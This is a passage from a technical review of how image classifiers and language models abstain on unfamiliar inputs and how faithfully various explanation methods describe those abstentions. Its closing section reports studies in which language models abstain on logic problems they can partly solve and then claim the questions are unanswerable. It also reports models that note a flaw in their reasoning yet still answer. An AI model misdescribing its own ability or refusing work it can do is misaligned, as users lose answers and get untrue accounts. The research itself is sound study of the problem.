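Choi and colleagues learn the concepts and g together. Training rewards correct labels from the rebuilt features, coherent concepts that don't duplicate each other, and high separability. It penalises differences between the original and rebuilt features and between the detector's original and new scores. The penalty on score differences also covers unfamiliar images, so developers need a collection of them.

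### Enough for the classifier, too little for its detector

Choi and colleagues tested the method on an animal classifier with 50 classes, which labelled 92% of test images correctly. For the unfamiliar images used to learn the concepts, they chose 30,000 everyday photographs without any of these animals. The unfamiliar test images came from other collections. The five detectors were the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, ODIN (which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before applying softmax), and a later variant of ODIN.

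The table gives detection completeness when the unfamiliar images are photographs of places. The first column of results is for concepts learned by an earlier method that accounts for only the classifier.

| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier | Concepts learned for both |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
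| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

In the softmax test, the concepts learned for the classifier alone had a classification completeness of 0.977, so they preserved nearly all of its accuracy. But their detection completeness was 0.774, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.81. On pictures of textures, their detection completeness was only 0.593, compared with 0.937 for the concepts learned for both the classifier and the detector.

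A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while a softmax detector's decision depends on how high that probability is. Suppose the original features give "collie" a probability of 0.95 and the features rebuilt from the concepts give it 0.55. The label stays the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.8 now rejects the image. Developers therefore can't assume that concepts that explain a classifier's labels will also explain its abstentions.

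With all five detectors, the concepts learned for both tasks also preserved slightly more of the classifier's accuracy than the earlier method's concepts did. But there are more of them to examine. In one comparison, Choi and colleagues had 100 distinct concepts left after removing duplicates, compared with 44 for the earlier method.

### A collie that was not a collie

Choi and colleagues rank the concepts by Shapley score, the average amount by which a concept raises detection completeness when it joins a set of other concepts. They calculate it separately for each predicted class. Suppose there are only two concepts for "collie". "Furry dog skin" alone gives a completeness of 0.7, "oval dog face" alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.9. The skin concept adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley score is the average, 0.55. The face concept adds 0.5 if it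 comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.35.

The user sees a bar chart of an image's scores on the most important concepts, beside the average scores of familiar images that the detector correctly accepted. For the energy detector and the label "collie", the top two concepts were furry dog skin and an oval dog face. One image from the collection of places received this label, and the detector accepted it as familiar. This counted as an error in the test, but the image scored as high on furry dog skin as ordinary collies do, and Choi and colleagues confirm that the texture was there. They call the acceptance an understandable mistake. It may not be entirely the detector's mistake, since every picture in the collection counted as unfamiliar, whatever it showed.

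In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector rejected the image, although horses were among the 50 classes. The image's concept scores were very different from a collie's and also unusual for a horse. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training set, such as ones with black and white hair. They report that a wrong label from the classifier was the most common source of the detector's errors.

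These bar charts are weaker evidence about a single decision than they appear. The Shapley score ranks concepts for all images labelled "collie", and the user then compares the bars by eye. Neither step measures how much a concept changed the score of a particular image. A developer could test this directly by setting one concept score to its usual value, rebuilding the features with the network g, and checking whether the detector now accepts the image. Choi and colleagues do not report such a test. They also did no user study, and argue that one would be difficult because people would have to judge from a few examples what is normal across the whole training set.

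### What high completeness proves

Detection completeness is an average over many images, so it can be perfect even when the concepts give the wrong decision on some of them. Suppose a detector rejects images that score below 2.5:

| Image | Score with original features | Score with rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 4 | 2 |
| Familiar B | 2 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar C | 3 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar D | 1 | 1 |

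In both columns, a familiar image outranks an unfamiliar one in three of the four pairs, so both AUROCs are 0.75 and completeness is 1. But the original detector rejects B and accepts A, and using the rebuilt features reverses both decisions. An explanation of B's rejection based on the rebuilt features would therefore be unsound, because the detector accepts B when it uses them.

The penalty on differences between the detector's scores makes such swaps less likely. Choi and colleagues also show that the scores from rebuilt features have nearly the same distribution as those from the original features. That doesn't rule out swaps either, because the two columns above contain the same scores for each group of images. Choi and colleagues do not report the share of images on which both detectors reach the same decision, which would be more informative.

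High completeness shows that the concepts together contain enough information to reproduce the detector's performance, but it doesn't show that the detector uses the particular properties people have named. If someone replaced "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face" with two different mixtures of the same two directions, the network g could learn to unmix them, so the highest achievable completeness would be the same.

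Only the other parts of the training objective favour some directions over others, and these parts can conflict. When Choi and colleagues put more weight on separability, both detection completeness and the coherence of the concepts fell. Fewer image areas then matched each concept closely, which made the concepts harder to interpret.

The result may also depend on the unfamiliar images used in training. Choi and colleagues replaced the everyday photographs with heavily altered pictures of the 50 animals and repeated the test for the energy detector. Completeness fell only slightly, from 0.943 to 0.940 on places and from 0.936 to 0.927 on textures, but they left open whether the explanations stayed the same. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) instead searches for logical constraints that familiar images satisfy. The constraints it found depended on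 the unfamiliar images used in the search. They usually improved detection on a new set of images, but not when those unfamiliar images were random noise.

For the skin-lesion classifier, completeness measured on photographs of places would be weak evidence about whether the learned concepts capture ink. If no image used to learn the concepts contains ink, training does not reward learning a concept for it, and the rebuilt features may omit it. The explanation of the abstention could then refer only to changes in other concepts, such as a lower score for "even skin".

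### Names that may not fit unfamiliar images

The learned concepts are unnamed directions. Choi and colleagues illustrate each one with the areas of familiar images that match it best, and people name the concept by deciding what those areas have in common. A name that suits those areas may be wrong for an unfamiliar image that produces the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's features as a list in which only a limited number of entries are active for any image. GPT-5.5 names each entry based on the training images that activate it most strongly. The detector compares an image's active entries with the average for its predicted class and rejects the image if the similarity is too low.

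Karmacharya and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the names of the most active entries fitted 200 familiar and 400 unfamiliar images. The names fitted the familiar images more often, especially in later layers. They see this as a useful sign of how unfamiliar images affect the network, but warn against reading the pattern across layers as causal. For a doctor, this means the names are less reliable on unfamiliar images, which are the ones that most need explaining.

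The most active concepts also may not be the ones that led to the rejection. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) found that unfamiliar images activate the main features of the class they are mistaken for, but more weakly than familiar images do. For example, nature photographs that a classifier labelled as plant pots activated the features typical of plant pots but hardly any of those typical of rosehips. A list of the most active concepts could therefore make such a photograph look like an ordinary plant pot, although the weakness of those features distinguishes it from one.

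### Flagging unusual concept use

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that shows how a classifier's use of concepts for an image differs from what is normal for the image's class. PCX measures how much each concept contributed to the predicted class, not just how active it was. It passes the class output back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. For simplicity, Dreyer and colleagues treat each feature channel in a layer as one concept.

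For every class, the method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the concepts' contributions in the training images. The centre of each distribution, called a prototype, represents a typical pattern of concept use. Users see the training image closest to it. A new image is an outlier if its pattern has a low likelihood under the mixture for its predicted class. The explanation lists which concepts contributed more or less than in the nearest prototype. In one example, water contributed more than usual to the classification of a photograph labelled "flamingo", and the colour red contributed less.

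With classifiers trained on 200 bird species, this likelihood separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.920 for softmax and 0.874 for energy. Energy did slightly better on average with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

The listed differences come from the same numbers as the likelihood, but the largest difference may not be the one that lowered the likelihood most. This is because the likelihood, like the Mahalanobis score, measures differences in units of normal variation. Suppose the contribution of water is 0.10 above the prototype, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that of red is 0.05 below, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Water would be first on the list, but if the two vary independently, water lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.5, while red lowers it by 12.5. Dreyer and colleagues describe a version of the comparison that accounts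 for normal variation, which would give a doctor a more faithful list.

They also tested their explanations by removing the concepts most relevant to the nearest prototype and measuring how far the class output fell. The drop is evidence about which concepts support the label, but it doesn't establish which ones made the image an outlier.

The method can help explain why a detector misses an unfamiliar input. In one case, the detector accepted a blurry picture from an unrelated collection as a familiar "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties had a low resolution and the classifier had learned to associate blur with that label. The detector treats an image as ordinary if the classifier labels it for the usual reasons, even if those reasons are wrong. For the class "carton", for example, the most characteristic concept was a watermark that appeared on many of the training pictures.

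In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied the method to drone images of a flood. A network trained to find cars had mistaken a roof window for a white car. The method flagged this detection as an outlier because a concept named "white vehicle side windows" contributed much more than in the nearest prototype. The warning was justified, and the concept plausibly points to the cause of the error. But the concept's name was wrong for this image, so a rescue worker would have to work out that the concept had responded to a roof window.

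Heydari and colleagues also found a prototype made up of blurry cars, which covered 11% of the training examples. They suggest warning users when a new detection is closest to that prototype. They describe their work as a pilot study, show a single flagged error, and do not report how many correct detections the same rule would flag.

### A statistical test with pictures of concepts

*STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) combines a nearest-neighbour detector with similar pictures of concepts. The detector finds the training images of the predicted class whose features are closest to those of the new image (500 of them in the main tests). It then measures the distances from the new image to these neighbours, and from the neighbours to their own nearest neighbours. If the new image is familiar, the first set of distances should be no larger than the second. The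 system checks this with a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the distances without assuming that they follow a particular distribution, and rejects the image if the p-value is too low.

With ImageNet as the familiar set and a transformer network, STOOD-X reached an AUROC of 0.819 on unfamiliar images similar to the training set, the best of the twelve methods compared. It reached 0.922 on less similar images. Several other methods did better than STOOD-X with an older type of network.

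A p-value here is the chance of seeing distances at least as large as those observed if the image belongs to the training distribution. Sevillano-García and colleagues instead present it as the percentage chance that the image belongs. The p-value also depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Suppose a distance from the new image exceeds a distance between neighbours in 60% of random pairs. If all the distances were independent, the p-value would be about 0.16 with 9 neighbours and less than one in a trillion with 500. They aren't independent, since all the distances from the new image involve that same image. The p-value can still rank images, but "2% membership" would mislead a doctor who took it literally.

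The system explains a decision by showing the closest neighbours and heat maps of their most prominent features, alongside heat maps of the same features in the new image. A familiar photograph of a tench, a type of fish, had a p-value of 52%. Its three main features included the fish and the head of the man holding it, so the network partly recognised tench by the people who catch them. An unfamiliar image that the network labelled as a fox had a p-value of 2%, and the feature that marked a fox's face in the neighbours marked a stone in this image.

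These explanations are only partly faithful, although Sevillano-García and colleagues call them faithful because they use the same neighbours as the test. The decision depends on the new image's distances to its 500 neighbours and on the distances between those neighbours, but in the examples users see only two of the neighbours and none of the distances between neighbours. The heat maps also show features prominent in the neighbours, which may not be the features that made the new image distant from them. For example, ink that appears in no training image is unlikely to be shown, even if it caused the rejection.

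## Classifiers whose reasons are part of the decision

Heat maps and concepts fitted after training can misrepresent a decision because a separate method produces them. Some developers therefore build systems that decide using the same image patches, training examples or rules they show the user. This removes much of the guesswork, but each system also relies on something the user does not see.

### Scoring the patches found in an image

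In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues present an image classifier that works like a score sheet. It has a list of prototypes, which are typical image patches such as a dog's ear, and computes how strongly each one is present in a photograph. The score of class k is

Σ p_d · w_dk,

where p_d is the presence of prototype d, from 0 to 1, and w_dk is its weight for the class. Weights are never negative, and more than 99% of them are zero. On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, the classifier got 92.0% right with 172 prototypes, of which it used about four per photograph. The user sees the matching patches and their weights, so anyone can check the sum.

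If a photograph contains none of the relevant patches, every class score is close to zero and the system abstains. Nauta and colleagues describe this output as "I haven't seen this before". To preserve it, they train on log((p·w)² + 1), which is zero whenever the evidence is zero, instead of using a common normalisation step that would turn some zeros into positive numbers.

To test the abstentions, they trained the classifier on pets, birds or cars and used the other two collections as unfamiliar images. They set a threshold for each class so that 95% of familiar images passed. The table shows how many unfamiliar images also passed.

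| Familiar images | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These are good results, but the task was fairly easy because the test included no unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training set, such as a cat of a breed the classifier had never seen.

Because of the thresholds, the message can also misdescribe the decision. A photograph may contain two of the three patches typical of a breed and still score below that breed's threshold. The score sheet would correctly list both patches, but the message "I haven't seen this before" would be misleading.

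A larger limitation is that PIP-Net can detect when familiar parts are missing, but not when something unfamiliar has been added, such as ink beside a skin lesion. If "irregular border" has a weight of 5 for "malignant" and "even brown colour" has a weight of 6 for "benign", a clean photograph with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 4.5 for "malignant" and 0.6 for "benign". Ink added to that photograph matches neither prototype, and because no weight is negative, it can't count against an answer. Unless the ink also disturbs the features of the patches that show the lesion, the scores stay the same and the system still answers.

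Presence scores can also be wrong for unfamiliar patches. For each patch, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes, and a prototype's presence score is its largest share from any patch. The shares only measure how well each prototype fits compared with the others, so a patch unlike anything in the training data can still give one prototype a share of 0.9, just as softmax can give a noise image a high class probability. If that prototype has a weight for some class, the score sheet will list it as found.

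### Neighbours at every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced in 2018, bases its decisions on training examples instead of patches. Papernot and Frosst explain the method in *How to know when machine learning does not know*. The system passes an input through an ordinary trained network and, at each layer, finds the k training examples with the most similar features. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours with a different label and uses this count as the nonconformity score in conformal prediction. It then chooses the label with the highest p-value. This p-value is the credibility of the answer.

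For example, with four layers and k = 10, there are 40 neighbours. Suppose 36 are malignant and 4 are benign. Then 4 neighbours disagree with the label "malignant" and 36 disagree with "benign". If 15 of 100 calibration examples have more than 4 disagreeing neighbours and none has more than 36, the p-values are 0.15 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign". The system answers "malignant" with a credibility of 0.15, or abstains if its threshold is higher. The neighbours determine the label, which can differ from the one the network would have given.

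Papernot and Frosst took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on the letters A to J in computer fonts. Softmax confidence was medium or high for many of the letters, but credibility was low for all of them. They got similar results with a network trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

The calculation uses only the neighbours' labels, not their distances, so a user who looks at the neighbours might wrongly assume that the system abstained because they were too different from the input. In the earlier example with classes near 0 and 10, all the nearest neighbours of an input at −40 belong to the first class, so credibility is as high as it can be. In a deep network, an unfamiliar input may have neighbours of different classes at different layers, which could explain why the method worked on the letters. Even then, the direct reason for abstaining is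 that the labels are mixed. Papernot and Frosst read mixed labels as a sign of an ambiguous input, but they also use low credibility to detect unfamiliar ones. A doctor shown neighbours with mixed labels couldn't tell whether the photograph was ambiguous or unfamiliar.

*Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (Sit, Keith and Bergen, 2024) describes a classifier that compares an image with one randomly chosen training example from each class. It repeats this 100 times and reports how often each label won. When it labels a picture of a coat "coat" in some rounds and "shirt" in others, the user can see which coats and shirts led to each result. These examples explain the label but not a rejection, because the system detects unfamiliar images by their distance to the nearest class average, which doesn't correspond to any picture. With clothes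 as the familiar images and digits as the unfamiliar ones, this distance reached an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network.

### Patterns that are present or missing

Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, add pattern detectors to a finished classifier. Their system, CODE, learns four or six for each class. Each one responds to a pattern that recurs in the training images of its class, which for birds might be a wing or a beak. CODE takes a detector's strongest response H anywhere in the image and converts it into a confidence:

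1 / (1 + exp(−(H − μ)/σ)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these responses in the training images of the class. An average response gives 0.5. CODE averages the confidences for each class, multiplies each average by the probability of the class, and adds up the results to get the score.

The explanation covers only the most probable class. It lists which of that class's patterns are present and which are missing, and shows a training image for each pattern present. Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider an explanation of one class enough to justify the decision and short enough to understand. The following example shows how such an explanation could mislead a doctor.

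| Class | Probability | Average pattern confidence | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Mole | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| Wart | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The score is 0.335, so with a threshold of 0.4 the system rejects the photograph. The explanation may still list every melanoma pattern as present. The score is low because the classifier gave most of the probability to other classes and did not find their patterns, but the user sees neither of these facts.

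CODE could avoid this by scoring only the most probable class, but it would then detect unfamiliar images less accurately. That change lowered its AUROC on clearly different images from 0.844 to 0.773 with ImageNet as the familiar set, and from 0.868 to 0.845 on average across four familiar sets.

Calling a pattern "present" or "missing" also hides how far the response was from the cut-off. Xu-Darme and colleagues give 0.3 as an example cut-off, which corresponds to a response about 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. If responses follow a bell curve, about a fifth of ordinary training images fall below this, so one missing pattern is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

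CODE marks a pattern in the image using SmoothGrads, a separate method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The marked area does not affect the score. If SmoothGrads highlighted a bird's wing when the detector had responded to the branch behind it, the explanation would be wrong but the decision would be the same.

In standard tests, CODE's average AUROC was slightly lower than that of the maximum softmax probability, at 0.800 against 0.819 for unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones and 0.868 against 0.879 for clearly different ones. When Xu-Darme and colleagues gradually blurred, darkened or rotated familiar images or added noise to them, CODE's average confidence tracked the strength of these changes more closely than the scores of the 13 other methods did. But CODE's explanation can't identify such changes. If poor light weakens every response, it lists the wings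 and beak as missing without indicating that the picture is dark. Xu-Darme and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### Rules that an input breaks

A rule about the world can be a more informative reason than a missing pattern. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (2024), Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier use three networks to identify the type, colour and shape of German traffic signs. They then check the results against rules such as

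stop sign → red and octagonal.

The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of type, colour and shape, but the rules allow only 43, one for each type of sign. The system rejects any image for which the networks produce a forbidden combination.

In one example, the first network labels an unrelated picture "priority road" with 100% confidence. Priority road signs in Germany are yellow squares, but the other networks detect a red square. This breaks the rule, so the system rejects the picture. The broken rule is a faithful reason for the rejection, because one broken rule is enough to reject a picture whatever the confidence. A person can also check this reason against the picture, unlike a low familiarity score.

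Some unfamiliar pictures break no rule. The rule check alone reached an AUROC of 0.861. For a yes-or-no check, this means the rate of rule-breaking was 72 percentage points higher for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar signs, so up to 28% of the unfamiliar pictures passed. For these, the system applies a threshold to the three networks' average softmax score, and if it rejects one, it has no broken rule to give as the reason. The full system had an AUROC of 0.9985, compared with 0.9977 for the softmax average alone, so on this task the rules mainly added reasons and improved detection only slightly.

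A broken rule shows that the networks' results conflict, but not which result is wrong. In another example from Kirchheim and colleagues, a real sign is partly covered. The first network wrongly labels it "keep right", a sign that should be a blue circle, while the others correctly detect a yellow square. Rejecting the label is correct, but the sign is one the system was trained on. In a test with photographs of primates, the system had mislabelled 47% of the familiar images that the rules rejected, compared with 19% of all familiar images. The rules lowered the AUROC there from 0.959 to 0.922, although a user might still want wrong labels withheld.

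The colour and shape are also only what the networks detect, so when the input isn't a traffic sign, "red square" may not describe anything a person can see in it. The check relies on the networks making different mistakes on such inputs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, a follow-up from 2025, tested the rule check with three networks that share all but their last layer, and its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.477, slightly below chance. One likely reason is that when the networks use the same features, an unfamiliar picture that resembles a stop sign will also be classified as red and octagonal.

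Traffic law fixes the colour and shape of every sign, but few subjects have such strict rules. The follow-up therefore gives each rule a weight, learned from familiar images. Breaking the rule that stop signs are octagonal raises the rule score by about 4.89. The system then multiplies the rule score by a number from an ordinary detector:

score = −(total weight of the rules satisfied) × (share of familiar images at least as unusual).

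Scores closer to zero count as more unusual. Suppose the weights add up to 100 and the system rejects images that score above −5. A square "stop sign" that looks ordinary to the detector, with a share of 0.5, scores −95.11 × 0.5 = −47.6, so the system accepts it despite the broken rule. An image that satisfies every rule but has a share of 0.04 scores −4, so the system rejects it. The broken rule changes the outcome only in borderline cases, such as a share of 0.051, where the score is −4.85 if the rule is broken and −5.1 if it isn't. A message listing the broken rules would therefore be accurate about the rule score but could be wrong about the decision.

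Weighted rules are more flexible, which helped on photographs of faces, where they reached an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.545 for strict rules combined with the average softmax score. However, an algorithm chose these rules for how well they detected unfamiliar images, and they include "heavy makeup → grey hair". If a rule's weight is negative, breaking it makes an image count as more familiar. A user who took such a rule for a fact about the training photographs would be badly misled.

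For skin lesions, a rule could catch ink only if the developers had thought to train a network that detects it.

### Features that guarantee an abstention

Logic can also provide a reason after the decision, with a proof that the reason is sufficient. In *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024) explain the same kind of linear classifier as Fernandes and Rocha, with a lower and an upper threshold. Their procedure starts with all the feature values and tries to remove them one at a time. It removes a value if the classifier would still abstain no matter what values that feature and those already removed took. It checks this using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the extremes of a linear function, with one calculation for each threshold.

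Suppose the score is 2a + b + c − 2, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the system abstains when the score is between −1.1 and 1.1. It abstains on an input where all three features are 0.5, because the score is 0. If the procedure starts with a, it removes a, because the score can then range only from −1 to 1. Letting b vary as well would widen the range to −1.5 to 1.5, so b has to stay, and so does c. The explanation is "b and c are 0.5". If the procedure starts with b and c instead, it removes both and ends with "a is 0.5". Both explanations are correct and neither contains a redundant feature, but the first is twice as long. The method of Fernandes and Rocha, described in the first section, always finds the shortest explanation.

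Even the shortest explanations can be too long to read. For one rejected picture of a handwritten digit, Fernandes and Rocha's explanation used 417 of the 784 pixels, some of them outside the strokes, compared with 495 for the earlier procedure. Abstentions tend to need longer explanations than labels because the score has to stay between two thresholds. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible combination of values of the remaining pixels, including many that look like noise. Anchors, a method that tests a reason only on sampled alterations, gives much shorter explanations without this guarantee. Its explanations for the rejected digits contained no pixels.

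Rocha Filho and colleagues expect their approach to be easy to adapt to neural networks. Such an explanation is straightforward to define for a network but much harder to compute. In a weighted sum, increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction, so the highest and lowest possible scores are easy to find. In a ReLU network, more ink can raise the score in one linear region and lower it in the next. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2^1000 combinations of active and inactive units, and a solver may have to rule out many of them for each pixel it tries to remove. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

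Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, reduce the problem by reasoning about prototypes instead of pixels. They study ProtoPNet, a forerunner of PIP-Net. It also scores classes by a weighted sum of prototype matches, but it shows the user only a fixed number of the strongest matches. They illustrate the danger of this with five prototypes for two kinds of penguin. The weights are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0 for "emperor" and 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15 for "royal".

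| Photograph | Strength of the five matches | Emperor score | Royal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 1, 8, 2 | 47 | 115 |
| Second | 6, 7, 1, 8, 2 | 137 | 115 |

In both photographs, the strongest match is the fourth prototype, a royal penguin's beak. If the system shows only the strongest match, it gives the same reason for opposite labels.

Soria and colleagues therefore add matches to the explanation until the matches guarantee the label. To avoid using a solver, they rely on the known distances between prototypes. If a patch is 2 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 10 away from another, the patch must be between 8 and 12 away from the second. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to other measures of similarity and list PIP-Net among the newer designs they have in mind.

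Both papers explain labels, but the same reasoning would give a short guarantee for some of PIP-Net's abstentions. Suppose the strongest match with any relevant prototype is 0.02 and the weights for each class add up to at most 15. Then no class can score more than 0.3. If every threshold is above 0.3, "no relevant patch matched by more than 0.02" is a complete reason for abstaining.

### Similar features, different appearance

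The main objection to prototypes and neighbours is that two patches can have similar features in the network without looking alike to a person. "This patch matched prototype 12" may be a faithful reason, but users see a picture of the prototype and supply their own description, such as "it has an irregular border", which may not be what the network measured.

Older prototype networks are trained so that images of the same class share prototypes, and a single prototype may therefore come to stand for two different features. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with cartoons of children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog, where one prototype may represent both the sun and the dog. Similarly, if many photographs of malignant lesions contained a ruler, one prototype could cover both rulers and irregular borders. An unfamiliar photograph with a ruler in it would then match that prototype,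 and the system might answer when it should abstain.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artifacts could mislead ProtoPNet's explanations and lead to incoherent decisions. Compression matters in practice because hospitals may save photographs differently. If compression moved a photograph's features away from every prototype, the system could abstain on an image that looked ordinary to a doctor.

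Nauta and colleagues measured how consistent prototypes are, using bird photographs in which the positions of body parts are known. For each prototype, they took the ten patches that matched it best and checked how often these contained the same part.

| Model | Network type | Patches showing the same part |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 14% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 36% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 46% |
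| PIP-Net | ResNet | 65% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 93% |

PIP-Net improved on ProtoPNet by 19 percentage points when both used the same type of network. The remaining 28 points came from switching to a newer type.

Much of PIP-Net's consistency comes from an extra stage of training before it learns any labels. The developers alter each training image in two ways that people would consider unimportant and train the network to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The features therefore reflect human judgement of similarity, but only for the kinds of alteration the developers chose, so consistency isn't assured under a type of compression or lighting they left out.

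Papernot and Frosst describe an attack that bears on the same objection. The attacker changes an image until its features at the first layer resemble those of a training image from another class. Its features at later layers then tend to resemble that class too, and the system can report high credibility for the wrong label, supported by neighbours of the wrong class. But many of the altered images of house numbers also became ambiguous to people, so in those cases similar features did accompany some visible similarity.

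The consistency tests are weaker evidence about abstentions than about labels, because they used familiar birds and only the ten best matches for each prototype. In another test, on 158 classes of objects, Nauta and colleagues included every patch with a presence score above 0.5 and found that 92% of them showed the same part, but these images were familiar too. An abstention often depends on weak matches in an unfamiliar image, where the pictures that illustrate a prototype may be a poorer guide. Karmacharya and colleagues found this to be true of the names of learned concepts.

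## Reasons that language models give in words

A language model can also classify inputs. The developer lists the classes in a prompt, adds the input and lets the model write a label or "unknown", one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone asks why it abstained, the model writes its reason in the same way. PIP-Net's score sheet is part of its calculation, but nothing guarantees that a language model's written reason reflects the calculation that led it to abstain. Training favours text that people or automatic checks approve of, and they may approve of "the photograph is too blurred" whether or not blur affected the decision, so a written reason can easily be plausible without being faithful.

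The timing of the reason also matters. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate each token based on the ones before it, so this text can influence the answer, though it may not. A reason that the model gives after abstaining can't have caused the abstention and is at best an accurate report of the cause.

### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the question asks for its dose at 5 mg per kilogram. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from almost none on one medical dataset to nearly all on a set of questions with no known answer. Larger models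 did hardly any better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave definite final answers.

Those models are now old, but some newer ones show the same gap between reasoning and answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, 404 unanswerable questions, some of them from AbstentionBench. It abstained on 47% of the questions, or 75% when a two-sentence instruction told it to abstain if a question was unanswerable. Without the instruction, the model correctly identified a flaw in the question during its reasoning in nearly four out of five cases, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

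Li and Gu then trained the model for ten steps on a single question, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but omitted the initial rate. The 42.7% figure fell to 4.5%, while abstentions on answerable questions rose from 0% to 3.2%. A simple test of the model's internal features distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. The training therefore seems to have made the model act more often on a diagnosis it could already make. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) suggests a mechanism, in which signals for abstention in a network's late layers fail to overturn an earlier commitment to answer.

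A written diagnosis is evidently not enough to make a model abstain. So when a model correctly writes "the initial rate is missing" and abstains, something else may have caused it to abstain.

The strongest recent models can be much better at recognising missing evidence. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models about landscape changes, using decades of satellite data. For 12 of the questions, the satellites had too few clear views to support any conclusion. In three runs of each of these questions, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each abstained all 36 times and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained only 5 times.

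### Abstentions on questions that had answers

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite error and asked models to explain it. In the 2026 revision, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem lists facts and a conclusion, which is true in half the problems and false in the rest.

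The models first chose between "True" and "False", then solved the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option. They chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

After models abstained, Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked them to answer again. The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test, Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown" and offered two reasons: the question was too difficult, or it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and dataset. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models can answer the questions but deny that they can.

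The 66.1% doesn't support this conclusion for every question. Ling and colleagues estimate that the models knew the answer to about 32% of the questions on which they had abstained. Out of 100 such questions, a model that knew 32 and guessed on the other 68 would get 32 + 34 = 66 right. They call this estimate a lower bound, but it depends on the model either knowing the answer to each question or guessing with a 50% chance of being right. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would get the same result without being sure of any answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule would have this model abstain on all of them. The 66.1% is also an average of results that varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano got only 52.5% right on FLD, which is no better than guessing, while the highest figure for any model and dataset was 83.4%.

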